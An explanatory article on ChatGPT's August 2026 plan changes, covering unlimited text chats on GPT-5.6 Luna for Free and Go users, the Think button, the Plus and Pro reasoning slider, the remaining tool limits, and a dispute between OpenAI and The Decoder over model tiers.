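# Unlimited text chats on GPT-5.6 Luna for free ChatGPT users, and the August 2026 changes to the paid plans

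## What did OpenAI announce on 6 August 2026?

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced that free ChatGPT users would soon be able to send unlimited text messages. Until then, they could send only a limited number of messages to the main model in any five-hour window. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) extended the same offer to Go, the cheapest paid plan. Free and Go accounts would move to a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a new Think button would give Luna more time on a hard question. OpenAI attached "abuse guardrails" to the unlimited chats and kept its limits on file uploads, images and other tools.

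Subscribers to the more expensive plans, Plus and Pro, got a retuned version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model than Luna. They also got a slider that sets how much reasoning the model does for an answer.

OpenAI says 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week. The announcement does not split that figure between free and paying users, but a change to the default model for free accounts clearly affects many people. Free users gained messages on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), a guide to the free tier, Luna was the only model that free accounts could use as of August.

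### The plans, and the three parts of ChatGPT

OpenAI sells ChatGPT to individuals on four plans: Free, Go, Plus and Pro. Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users* lists Go at $8 a month, Plus at $20 and Pro at $200, and reports a second Pro subscription at $100 for heavy users who wanted more than Plus but found $200 too expensive. These two Pro subscriptions differ mainly in how much use they allow. OpenAI has described Plus as the plan for lighter use and the $100 Pro plan as one for people who rely on the advanced tools throughout the week. A third Pro subscription, at $500, followed on 29 September. Companies and universities buy separate plans, which the August announcement did not cover.

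A plan gives access to up to three products. Chat is the conversation that most people mean by "ChatGPT". Work is an agent, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A user might ask it to go through files and connected apps and produce a finished spreadsheet or presentation. Codex is a similar agent for writing and reviewing software. OpenAI launched Work on 9 July 2026 and, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, released a desktop app with all three products the same day.

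The August changes applied only to Chat. Work and Codex have separate allowances, so removing the cap on text chats did not give Free users more Codex usage.

### The GPT-5.6 models

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, which OpenAI named after the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work, and Luna as the fast and affordable one. Notebookcheck explained at the July launch that, in this new naming scheme, the number indicates the generation and the name indicates a capability tier that OpenAI intends to keep across generations. "Luna" alone therefore refers to a tier, and a GPT-6 Luna is a different model from GPT-5.6 Luna.

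OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in two steps, starting with a limited preview on 26 June. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which reports the release's safety and capability tests, says that the US government requested the restriction and that the participants were a small group of trusted partners whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an outside account of the preview, goes further and says the government selected the users.

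General release followed on 9 July. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) reported that access was opening that day in ChatGPT and Codex and might take 24 hours to reach everyone. The models available depended on the plan. According to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026), published three days later, Sol was open only to Plus, Pro and the business plans. Free and Go users got Terra, the middle GPT-5.6 model, but only for agent tasks in Work and Codex. Their regular chats stayed on the older default, GPT-5.5 Instant. Free users went about a month without a GPT-5.6 model in regular chats.

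Earlier GPT-5 families included smaller models labelled "mini" and, below that, "nano". OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Luna* states that Luna "roughly corresponds to the nano model tier used in earlier GPT-5 families." The price list on the same page supports this, since developers now pay almost the same for Luna as for GPT-5.4 nano. *GPT 5.6 release*, by the blogger ndurner, quotes a matching line from OpenAI's July documentation that places another GPT-5.6 model, apparently Terra, at the mini level.

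Before August, free accounts that used up their GPT-5.5 Instant messages were switched to GPT-5.5 Instant Mini. Going by the labels, the new default is one step below that old fallback, but that doesn't mean answers got worse.

The tiers rank models only within one generation, so a new small model can outperform an older, larger one. Luna scored higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on factual accuracy in OpenAI's August tests.

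OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for the change, distinguishes the models by month of release. OpenAI released the August versions of Sol and Luna for Chat on 6 August, replacing GPT-5.5 Instant. The July versions stayed in use in Work and Codex. A score published for "GPT-5.6 Sol" in July is therefore for a different model from the one Plus subscribers use in Chat.

### Tokens, thinking levels and rate limits

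A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model processes or generates. OpenAI also charges developers by the token.

The thinking level is the amount of reasoning text that a model may produce before it answers. Android Authority found five positions on the new slider: Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings to capture "the vast majority of usage".

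A rate limit is a cap on use within a set time, counted in messages, tokens, minutes of audio or something else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the help page for the previous default model, describes a typical one. Go and Plus users could send up to 160 messages every three hours, after which their chats switched to a mini model until the limit reset. OpenAI didn't publish a number for the free users' cap, which applied to a five-hour window and could vary with the market, system load and the user's own usage.

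A model that reasons before it answers costs more to run because it generates more text. Language models produce text one token at a time, and each token requires another round of computation. If a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, it generates eleven times as many tokens as it would for the answer alone, and the user waits longer. The reasoning can improve the answer because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on an intermediate result, check it, or drop it and try another route. This tends to help most with mathematics, code, planning and questions with several conditions. It makes almost no difference to a simple factual question, such as what the capital of Australia is, and it can't supply a fact the model never learned unless the model also searches the web. Long reasoning can also go wrong, so it often improves the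 answer but doesn't always.

Axios warned in July that higher reasoning settings take longer and bring users on capped plans to their limits sooner. Where text is uncapped, OpenAI bears the cost of the extra computing, which gives it a reason to make quick answers the default and leave longer reasoning to a separate button.

### When each change arrived

OpenAI staged the release over about a week. The Plus and Pro changes came first, on Thursday 6 August. Luna was to become the Free and Go default "this week", and unlimited text chats and the Think button were to follow in the week beginning Monday 10 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported the same order on 7 August. Some headlines described changes that had not yet happened, and Notebookcheck cautioned readers that only the paid plans had changed so far.

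There is good evidence that Sol and the slider arrived on time, because Android Authority described them as available on the day of the announcement and showed them in use. The evidence for the Think button is less complete. An entry in OpenAI's release notes for 14 August, the Friday of the promised week, lists the button for Free and Go on the web but does not mention the phone apps.

The evidence is thinner for the two changes that affected free users most, Luna becoming the default and the removal of the cap on text chats. The release notes have no separate entry for the day either happened. Engadget treats both as in place "as of August 2026", but it takes the timing of the unlimited chats from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's later help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, gives firmer confirmation of the unlimited chats. In early December it stated in the present tense that Free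 and Go users have unlimited everyday text chats. The cap therefore did come off, most likely in the week of 10 August, though the exact day is uncertain.

The default model for Free and Go accounts may have changed again since August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October say that these accounts would begin moving to GPT-6 Luna the next day. The December help page still names GPT-5.6 Luna as their model, but it also says that the model "is becoming" the default, which looks like wording left over from August. The dated October entry seems the better guide to what OpenAI intended, but it does not establish how far the rollout got.

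The table below compares Chat on each plan before the announcement and after the August rollout. The earlier message limits come from the GPT-5.5 help page.

| Plan | Monthly price, August 2026 | Chat before 6 August | Chat after the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.5 Instant up to a variable cap every 5 hours, then a mini model | GPT-5.6 Luna with unlimited text; Think button |
| Go | $8 | GPT-5.5 Instant up to 160 messages every 3 hours, then a mini model; 10 manually selected Thinking messages every 5 hours | GPT-5.6 Luna with unlimited text; Think button |
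| Plus | $20 | GPT-5.5 Instant up to 160 messages every 3 hours, then a mini model; July version of GPT-5.6 Sol for longer thinking | August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for both quick answers and longer thinking; slider |
| Pro | $100 or $200 | GPT-5.5 Instant; July version of GPT-5.6 Sol for longer thinking | August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for both quick answers and longer thinking; slider |

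## What is unlimited for Free and Go accounts, and what is still capped?

Free and Go users can now send unlimited ordinary text messages. OpenAI still limits most other chat features, such as file uploads, image creation and voice. Each conversation also has a maximum length, but users can start a new one immediately after reaching it.

### The old message caps

Users who reached the old cap could keep chatting, but ChatGPT switched them to a mini model, even partway through a task. Zapier, a software company that publishes guides to other firms' products, found the mini model noticeably weaker on nuanced or complex tasks such as detailed analysis.

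Go users can't have reached their limit often. It allowed 160 messages in three hours, or nearly one a minute, and few people read answers and reply that fast.

The free cap was much tighter. OpenAI gave no number for GPT-5.5 Instant, so the best available figure is a third-party count for an older default model, GPT-5.3 Instant. Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026), which compares the plans as of March, lists a free allowance of 10 messages every five hours, or about 50 a day for someone who used every window in full. This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI let the free limit vary and may have set a different one for GPT-5.5 Instant.

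If it is even roughly right, Free users gained far more in August than Go users, who may only have got back something OpenAI had already advertised. According to iDrop News' *OpenAI Breaks the $20 Barrier with New ChatGPT Go Tier*, OpenAI initially offered Go subscribers ten times the free tier's messages and unlimited chatting on GPT-5.2 Instant, the default at the time. By the time of GPT-5.5, the plan had its 160-message cap.

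### What "unlimited" covers

OpenAI offers free users "unlimited everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse," according to its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* as of 2 December. It makes the same offer to Go subscribers on its Go help page.

OpenAI doesn't define "everyday", but its help page about ChatGPT's models lists the offer under "Instant limits", which suggests that OpenAI means typed messages that get a quick answer. The Think button seems to be uncapped too. Engadget reported in August that using it doesn't count against a separate limit, as long as the request doesn't also involve files or other tools.

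A question that needs a web search probably counts as everyday text, because OpenAI's FAQ includes search among the free features and leaves it out of the list of tools with their own limits. But OpenAI also reserves the right to limit "other tools" that it doesn't name, so it may cap heavy searching.

### What counts as abuse

OpenAI gave three examples of prohibited use on its help page for GPT-5.5, all taken from its Terms of Use:

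- extracting data automatically, for instance with a script that sends prompts and saves the replies
- sharing an account's login details or letting someone else use the account
- reselling access, or using ChatGPT to run another company's service

Each of these lets one free account generate as much use as many ordinary accounts. A person who reads the replies might send a few hundred messages on a very busy day, while a script could send that many in minutes. A developer who connected a free account to an app would also avoid paying for OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models for a fee.

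When the safeguards detect possible misuse, OpenAI may temporarily restrict the account. ChatGPT notifies the user, who can contact OpenAI support if the restriction looks like a mistake. OpenAI says it restores access if it finds no violation. It also says support staff do not reset ordinary tool limits, although they will investigate if the count looks wrong or access doesn't return on time.

OpenAI does not publish how many messages would trigger a restriction or how long one lasts, so heavy users who follow the rules can't tell in advance whether they will be restricted. The same condition already applied to Pro, the most expensive plan. In June, OpenAI's *Pricing* page described Pro's unlimited features as "subject to abuse guardrails".

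### The tools that still have limits

OpenAI publishes very few numbers for the remaining limits. The table gives the position for the main ones.

| Feature | Free | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday text messages | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| File and image uploads | Limited; no number published | Higher limit; no number published |
| Image creation | Limited; no number published | Higher limit; no number published |
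| Data analysis | Limited; no number published | Higher limit; no number published |
| Voice | Limited; no number published | Up to 3 hours a day on GPT-Live-1 mini |

In March, Zenken listed limits of three file uploads per 24 hours and three images a day for Free accounts. That was before the August change, and OpenAI may have changed the limits since. When OpenAI released a new image model on 8 September, it said the existing image limits would stay the same.

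ChatGPT also saves uploaded files for later use in a Library, which holds up to 512 MB on a Free account. A separate limit applies to how many files a user can upload in a given period, so someone with storage left may still have to wait before adding another.

In data analysis, ChatGPT writes and runs code on a user's data, for example to add up the columns of a spreadsheet or chart them. Analysing a spreadsheet may therefore count against two allowances, one for uploading files and one for data analysis.

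On 9 September, OpenAI set the three-hour voice limit for Go and moved Go subscribers from the full GPT-Live-1 voice model to the mini version, which Free accounts already used by default. OpenAI has not said how many minutes Free accounts get. An earlier version of the free-tier FAQ listed voice among the limited tools. The shorter list in the December version omits it, but the help page about models still includes it, so the limit probably still applies.

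Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, such as practising a language. Free users can chat with existing ones until they reach a separate limit, and then they have to wait. Nobody on a personal plan, from Free to Pro, can make new ones.

Scheduled tasks, such as a morning summary of the news on some subject, are one of the few features with a published numerical limit. Since 25 August, Free users have been able to keep up to three active at a time, each running at most once a day. Deep research, in which ChatGPT searches many sources and writes a long report, is also limited for Free users, but without a published figure.

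Reaching one of these limits doesn't affect the others. A user who has run out of images can still send text messages, and ChatGPT shows when image creation will be available again. In August, Engadget instead described a single weekly limit that users could check under Usage in the Settings menu. OpenAI's December FAQ, which is newer and first-hand, describes separate limits with separate waiting times. Upgrading to Plus, Pro or Business resets the limits immediately, but OpenAI's answer about this doesn't mention Go.

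### Why a single chat can still fill up

A language model's context window is the most text it can take into account at one time. The window has to hold the user's messages and the model's replies so far, the text of any files the model is reading, OpenAI's instructions to the model, and any saved memories about the user.

In June, OpenAI said free users had a total context window of 27,000 tokens with GPT-5.5 Instant, with room for about 12 pages of input. Its help page for the same model listed 16,000 tokens. The two figures may measure different things, because only part of the total is available for the user's text. OpenAI's free-tier FAQ doesn't give a figure for GPT-5.6 Luna.

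Suppose that instructions, memories and the model's own processing take 7,000 of the 27,000 tokens in the June figure, leaving 20,000 for the conversation. If a typical question is 100 tokens long and the answer 300, the chat has room for about 50 exchanges. If the user pastes in a 1,500-token draft each time and gets back a rewrite of the same length, the chat is nearly full after six exchanges. This is why OpenAI says there is no fixed number of messages per chat.

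When the window is full, ChatGPT shows a notice such as "Context window full" or "Chat memory full". Despite the word "memory", the limit applies only to that conversation, so deleting saved memories or clearing other chats won't help. Waiting doesn't help either, as the notice comes with no reset time.

The user can start a new chat immediately, and ChatGPT may offer to carry over a summary of the old one. The summary keeps some of the context but can omit an earlier instruction or the exact wording of a passage. This matters much more to someone editing a contract or a poem than to someone asking about recipes, and OpenAI recommends that people editing a text paste the passage itself into the new chat. The user can still read the old conversation in full.

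A summary also takes up space. If the new chat fills up after a few messages, OpenAI advises opening another one without the summary and pasting in only the question or paragraph that needs work. The notice may also offer a paid upgrade that lets the user continue in the same chat.

With the message cap gone, the context window is probably the limit that people who only type will meet most often.

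### A day on a free account

A student with a Free account might ask 40 short questions in a morning while writing an essay on the history of vaccination. The default model answers all of them under the new rule. With the March limit of ten messages, a mini model would have answered the last 30.

At lunchtime she uploads a 30-page PDF, which uses one of her file uploads, and asks for its main argument. If she adds it to the morning's chat, it has to share space with her earlier questions, so a new chat would work better. Thirty pages would not have fitted into the context window that OpenAI described for free accounts in June, and ChatGPT may have to work from selected passages. If a detail matters, she should check it in the PDF or paste in the relevant page.

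It isn't clear whether her follow-up questions about the PDF count as everyday text. She is only typing, but ChatGPT is still processing a file, and Engadget's description of the Think button suggests that OpenAI may treat such requests differently. If she reaches a file limit, she can paste a paragraph from the PDF as text.

In the afternoon she revises her draft, pasting in a long section each time, until the chat is full. She starts a new chat, pastes in the latest version and repeats her teacher's instructions, which a summary of the old chat might leave out.

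In the evening she asks for an illustration for the title page and then for several changes to it. These requests count toward her image limit. After a few attempts she reaches it, and ChatGPT shows when she can try again. While she waits, she can work on the caption, because text chats are unlimited.

### What Go still adds

OpenAI launched Go in India in August 2025 as a low-cost subscription, then expanded it to 170 more countries. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) announced that Go was available in every country where ChatGPT is, and called it the company's fastest-growing plan.

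Much of Go's appeal was that it allowed more chatting than Free. OpenAI's June pricing page listed five advantages over Free: more access to GPT-5.5 Instant, more messages, more uploads, more image creation and longer memory. The August change removed the first two, since both plans now have the same default model and unlimited text chats. The day after the announcement, the French technology site Clubic wrote that this would revive the debate about whether Go is worth having.

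Go's remaining advantage over Free is mostly higher limits on images, uploads and data analysis, though Zapier points out that it is hard to say how much higher because the limits aren't published. Go subscribers may also get longer conversations. OpenAI advertised a longer context window for Go in January, and its June help page listed 256,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 Thinking on every paid plan, including Go. The page gave no figure for GPT-5.5 Instant on Go.

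OpenAI has added a few smaller benefits since August. In September it announced that Go users could open files from Box, Dropbox and SharePoint in their Library, although a second availability note in the same entry omits Go. On 6 October it introduced audio uploads for paid subscriptions, so ChatGPT can transcribe or summarise a recorded lecture.

Go's price of $8 a month may still be reasonable for someone who regularly works with files or images, but someone who only types gets very little for it. Go doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, its Think button uses the same model as the free plan's, and both plans may show ads.

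### The free plan in December 2026

Unlimited text chats were still available on 2 December. A move to GPT-6 Luna was planned for October, but OpenAI's 2 December FAQ still named GPT-5.6 Luna, so it is unclear whether the move happened.

News outlets reported the October move as under way. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), published on a Chinese financial news site, said that GPT-6 Luna would gradually replace GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go users. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, also reported that the rollout included Free and Go. Both articles appeared on the day the rollout was due to begin and relied on OpenAI's announcement, so neither is evidence of how many accounts had switched.

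GPT-6 Luna is available to developers. According to the 10 November entry in *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of OpenAI's release notes, API customers can have the model's processing done in India, Japan or Australia. This doesn't settle which model free users get in Chat, because OpenAI often runs different models in different products.

The FAQ is the more recent document. In the summer it listed the Library limit as 500 MB, and OpenAI had since edited it without changing the model's name. But OpenAI reported no delay or reversal in its release notes for the rest of October, and an outdated line on a help page seems more likely than a rollout that stopped without announcement. Many free accounts were therefore probably using GPT-6 Luna by December. If so, the August test results for GPT-5.6 Luna describe a model those users no longer have.

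## Does the Think button give free users a stronger model?

No, the Think button only makes GPT-5.6 Luna reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI says on its help page about ChatGPT's models that Think uses Luna, not the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. The extra reasoning can improve an answer considerably, especially when the question takes several steps to work out.

OpenAI announced a move to GPT-6 Luna in October. If it went through, the Think button probably runs that model now, but it's a newer model from the same tier, so the answer wouldn't change much.

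### The button and the upgrade offer

In a desktop browser, the Think button is in the message box. On a phone, users open the + menu and select "Think harder", according to OpenAI's free-tier FAQ.

In its August announcement, OpenAI showed the button next to a dialog headed "Get smarter answers". The dialog offers a choice between upgrading to Plus and turning on deeper reasoning. Either could improve the answer, but Plus subscribers get Sol, while free users who turn on deeper reasoning still get Luna, with more reasoning. Because both options share a heading, a free user could easily turn on deeper reasoning and assume that ChatGPT had switched to a better model.

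Think isn't a free version of a setting on the paid slider either. Free and Go accounts can't use Medium or any higher level, according to OpenAI's table of thinking levels. Luna and Sol wouldn't be equivalent even if they reasoned for the same number of seconds. OpenAI wrote in its release notes in February that thinking time isn't directly comparable across models, because it tunes each one separately.

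### What longer reasoning can and can't fix

Suppose a user is choosing between two phone contracts. One costs $35 a month, plus $240 for the phone. The other costs $52 a month and includes the phone, with the first three months at half price. Over two years, the first contract costs 24 × $35 + $240 = $1,080. The second costs 24 × $52 = $1,248, minus a discount of 3 × $26 = $78, which makes $1,170. The first is $90 cheaper.

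These sums aren't hard, but a model that answers immediately may leave out the discount or the price of the phone. It is less likely to make these mistakes if it writes out both totals first.

Checking is particularly useful for a small model, which tends to make more mistakes per step. If a small model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will solve a ten-step problem only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). If it checks its work and corrects half of its mistakes, it will get each step right 97.5% of the time and the whole problem about 78% of the time. A larger model that gets 99% of steps right without checking would solve about 90% of such problems. These rates are invented, and real mistakes are often connected, but the example shows how longer reasoning can bring a small model closer to a large one without making them equal.

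More reasoning helps with planning for a similar reason. Someone might want to fit five errands into one afternoon when the pharmacy closes at four. A quick answer may set the order of the first errands before the model has taken the closing time into account. With more reasoning, the model can draft a schedule, find the conflict and reorder the errands before it answers.

Longer reasoning can't supply missing knowledge, which is a bigger problem for a small model. A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a smaller model has fewer of them. Luna may never have learned when a particular village church was built. With more time, it might estimate a date from the style of the tower, or recognise that it lacks the information. It might also build a more convincing case for the wrong century. Checking the answer doesn't solve this, because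 the model would be comparing one error with another from the same source.

Longer reasoning becomes useful again once a web search or a pasted document has put the right text in the chat, for instance when the model has to work out why two documents give different dates.

The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, an article on an AI news site, warns that smaller models are generally less reliable. Its example is a data analysis that the previous Instant model got completely wrong compared with a larger reasoning model. The warning is fair for quick answers but is less informative about Think, because the two models differed in both size and reasoning and the example doesn't show which difference caused the failure. If the cause was too little reasoning, a small model with more time might have avoided it.

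### What free users could use before

Free access to reasoning models has changed several times since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The table shows what Free accounts could use in Chat for harder questions.

| From | Model | How users got it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5's Thinking model, later GPT-5.1's | ChatGPT switched automatically |
| 11 December 2025 | A reasoning model under the label "Thinking" | Users selected Thinking in the tools menu |
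| 18 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini | Users selected Thinking in the + menu |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Users select Think |

With GPT-5, free users got a reasoning model without having to ask for one. A router sent most questions to a fast, cheap model and those that seemed difficult to a slower model that reasoned first (Fortune, 2025). Paying users could also select the Thinking model themselves, while free users depended on the router.

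These were full-size reasoning models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it said that both the Instant and Thinking versions would reach free users after the paid plans. For about four months, a difficult question on a free account could go to a model close to the top of OpenAI's range, though free users never had the more capable Pro version, which OpenAI kept for expensive plans.

The router led many more people to use reasoning models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly after the launch that their use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

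On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free and Go. In its release notes, OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". Free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking themselves. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, people on these plans preferred the standard chat experience. But a source familiar with the matter told WIRED that automatic switching had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that sending more questions to expensive models cost OpenAI money.

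These explanations are compatible. If people dislike waiting, some will complain and others will use the product less, and a slow answer also costs more to produce. OpenAI made a similar change on the paid plans in January 2026, when it shortened two of the thinking settings for GPT-5.2 after observing that users preferred faster responses. On 14 September, it ended automatic switching to Thinking for Plus and Pro too, except for safety reasons.

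The December change left free users with a reasoning option, but from 18 March 2026, selecting Thinking on a Free or Go account gave the user GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. Users on the higher plans fell back to the same model when they used up their allowance of the stronger GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI's June pricing page lists GPT-5 Thinking Mini as available to Free accounts and GPT-5.5 Thinking as unavailable. This is consistent with the March release note except for the name of the smaller model. The release note seems more reliable on the name because it is dated and describes a specific replacement, and because OpenAI had already retired the original GPT-5 Instant and Thinking from ChatGPT in February. Whichever name is right, free users had lost access to the full-size reasoning models before Luna arrived.

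It is less clear which model Go subscribers used for their ten Thinking messages every five hours. It may have been GPT-5.5 Thinking, since OpenAI's help page listed that model's context window for Go too, but the pricing page presented GPT-5.5 Thinking as something Plus added to Go. If Go subscribers did have GPT-5.5 Thinking, they lost a larger reasoning model in August and got longer reasoning on Luna in its place. If they had GPT-5.4 mini, they were in the same position as free users.

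### The dispute between The Decoder and OpenAI

In its headline on the August changes, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI "restricts free users to its weakest model". OpenAI contacted the site after publication to object to the idea of "free users being restricted to a weaker experience". The company said that Luna was the smallest GPT-5.6 model but still a step up from GPT-5.5 Instant, and that free users' capabilities had only grown.

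The Decoder revised the text and added a reply. Its author accepted that the free tier had improved in absolute terms, but maintained that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier (most capable) reasoning models, while acknowledging that this wasn't new. The author also wrote that many people don't realise there is a difference, because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT", and that the gap in quality was hard to miss in the site's own tests, which the article doesn't describe.

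Much of the disagreement arises because OpenAI compared the free plan in August with the free plan in July, while The Decoder mainly compared the free plan with the paid ones.

The headline is accurate about the model's place in the range, at least in Chat, where free users can't select another model. The word "restricts" is more misleading because it suggests that OpenAI had just taken away a stronger one. Free accounts had no full-size reasoning model to lose in August, and the new default made fewer factual errors than the old one in OpenAI's tests.

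OpenAI's claim that capabilities have only grown is well supported for quick answers but less so for hard questions. For those, Luna with Think should be compared with GPT-5.4 mini, the small reasoning model that free users could select before. Luna is newer but sits one tier lower. The August announcement compares Luna only with GPT-5.5 Instant, so it doesn't establish whether Luna or GPT-5.4 mini is better at hard questions.

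Free users can probably use more reasoning than before. Think appears to have no separate cap for text questions, so a student could use it on every problem in a homework set. Previously, ChatGPT's router selected which of those problems went to a reasoning model.

The Decoder's narrower point about frontier reasoning is correct for Chat. The release notes for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also support its claim that free users once had more. The gap between the plans didn't shrink afterwards, since OpenAI gave paying users GPT-6 Sol in October and announced only GPT-6 Luna for free accounts.

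### The larger model in Codex

The headline also omits Codex, where Free and Go users can use GPT-5.6 Terra, one tier above Luna. Oddly, this means a free user can get help from a larger model when fixing a program than when asking about a medical letter or a tenancy agreement.

Terra isn't much of a substitute for a stronger model in Chat, though. Users can't select it in ordinary conversations, and the June pricing page describes Codex access on the Free plan as limited. Using GPT-5.6 in Codex also requires a recent version of the ChatGPT desktop app or Codex's command-line tool. Some software developers may already have one of these, but most people who use ChatGPT for everyday questions won't.

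Axios reported in July that free users could use Terra in Work as well. OpenAI's help page from late October lists Terra for them only in Codex, and lists the GPT-5.6 models in Work only for Plus and the more expensive plans. The help page is newer and comes from OpenAI, so free users can probably use Terra only in Codex. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, it didn't include Free or Go in the rollout.

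Free users have some access to Terra, so the claim that OpenAI "restricts free users to its weakest model" is wrong if it covers everything in a free account. That access doesn't affect the author's later argument about frontier reasoning, because Terra isn't OpenAI's most capable model either.

### Do users know which model answers them?

The Decoder has twice claimed that most or many users don't know about the differences between models, first when OpenAI removed the router and again in August. This is plausible, but neither article cites a survey.

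Altman's figures are the closest thing to evidence of whether free users knew about the option, but they only measure use. The share of free users using reasoning models rose from less than 1% to about 7% after the router began choosing for them. Some people probably didn't know the option existed. Others may have known but preferred a quick answer, or had no question that needed a reasoning model.

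The figures suggest that few people will use a manual control. On the web, Think is easier to find than the old Thinking option because it is in the message box instead of a menu, but on phones it is still behind the + button. If free users select Think as rarely as they chose reasoning models before GPT-5, the quality of Luna's quick answers will matter far more to them than Think will.

OpenAI has given users at least two ways to find out which model they are using, though both help only users who think to check. In August 2025, The Decoder reported that hovering over the Regenerate button showed which model had written an answer. That October, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active if they asked.

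Before August 2026, it was harder for free users to tell which model they were using, because ChatGPT could switch to GPT-5.5 Instant Mini partway through a chat, and OpenAI left that model out of the model menu. Free text chats now stay on Luna, with or without Think. Free users may still not know that subscribers get a larger model, but their own is less likely to change mid-conversation.

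## What did Plus and Pro subscribers get?

Plus and Pro subscribers got a slider that sets how long GPT-5.6 Sol reasons before it answers, and a retuned Sol that gives shorter answers with less formatting. Sol also replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for their quick replies. In October, OpenAI began moving these subscribers to GPT-6 and kept the slider.

### The slider and its five positions

The slider works on the web, on phones and in the desktop app. In August, Android Authority reported that it opened from a speedometer icon in the app's toolbar. The slider has five positions, and the subscriber's plan determines which are available.

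| Position | What the user gets | Name before 10 June 2026 | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | Fast answers to everyday questions | Instant | Plus and Pro |
| Medium | Standard thinking | Thinking, Standard | Plus and Pro |
| High | Extended thinking | Thinking, Extended | Plus and Pro |
| Extra High | The longest thinking available with Sol | Thinking, Heavy | Pro |
| Pro | A more capable model for difficult or long-running tasks | Pro Standard and Pro Extended | Pro |

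The Plus plan goes up to High, according to the plan table on OpenAI's help page. That table dates from October, but OpenAI had already reserved Extra High for Pro plans in June, so the same limit almost certainly applied in August.

"Pro" is the name of both a subscription and a slider position. The positions from Instant to Extra High give the same model more or less time to reason. The Pro position switches to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, the most capable GPT-5.6 option.

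Reports disagree about which model runs Instant. KNTS wrote in *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats* that the slider's lowest position still used GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI announced that one model now handled both Instant replies and deeper reasoning, and Help Net Security reported the same. OpenAI is more likely to be right about its own product, and it also wrote in its system card that the August models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. KNTS may have described the menu as it was before the update reached every account.

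### When a thinking allowance runs out

Subscribers get limited use of the higher positions. OpenAI says that thinking limits depend on the plan, but its help page gives no numbers for Plus or Pro. When a subscriber reaches a limit, ChatGPT may continue "with another available model", which OpenAI doesn't name. In March it was GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, so a subscriber working through a hard problem may want to check which model is answering after a limit notice. ChatGPT shows when the allowance resets if that time is available.

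The rules for the Pro position are more specific, and they differ between the two main Pro subscriptions. These are the rules as of late October, when GPT-6 Pro had joined GPT-5.6 Sol Pro as a second option:

- On the $200 plan, a subscriber who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit drops automatically to GPT-5.6 at Medium. The subscriber can then select GPT-5.6 Sol Pro by hand, as long as its daily allowance and a combined daily allowance both have something left.
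- On the $100 plan, both Pro models draw on one weekly allowance, so switching between them gains nothing.

The automatic drop on the $200 plan is from the top of the slider to the second-lowest position. Someone who pays for the Pro models and doesn't notice the change could easily accept a weaker answer, even though Extra High may still be available.

It is less clear whether Plus subscribers have a cap on quick messages. With GPT-5.5 Instant, they could send 160 every three hours. In August, OpenAI promised unlimited text chats to Free and Go users but didn't mention Plus, and the help page section on Instant limits covers only those two plans. Plus may have a generous cap because its subscribers use a larger model that costs more to run, though it would be odd to cap quick messages on a $20 plan and not on a free one.

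### How it differs from the older controls

Before June, subscribers set the amount of reasoning with two controls. They first selected Instant, Thinking or Pro in a model picker. If they chose Thinking, they could then set the thinking time with a second control in the message box. Plus subscribers could choose Standard or Extended, and Pro subscribers could also choose Light or Heavy. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5, the second control worked only on the web, and the setting didn't carry over to phones.

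On 10 June, OpenAI merged the two controls into a single list and renamed the options. According to its release notes, Standard became Medium, Extended became High and Heavy became Extra High, while Light disappeared. Four of the slider's five positions already had their current names two months before the slider arrived. The fifth, Pro, combines two options from the June list.

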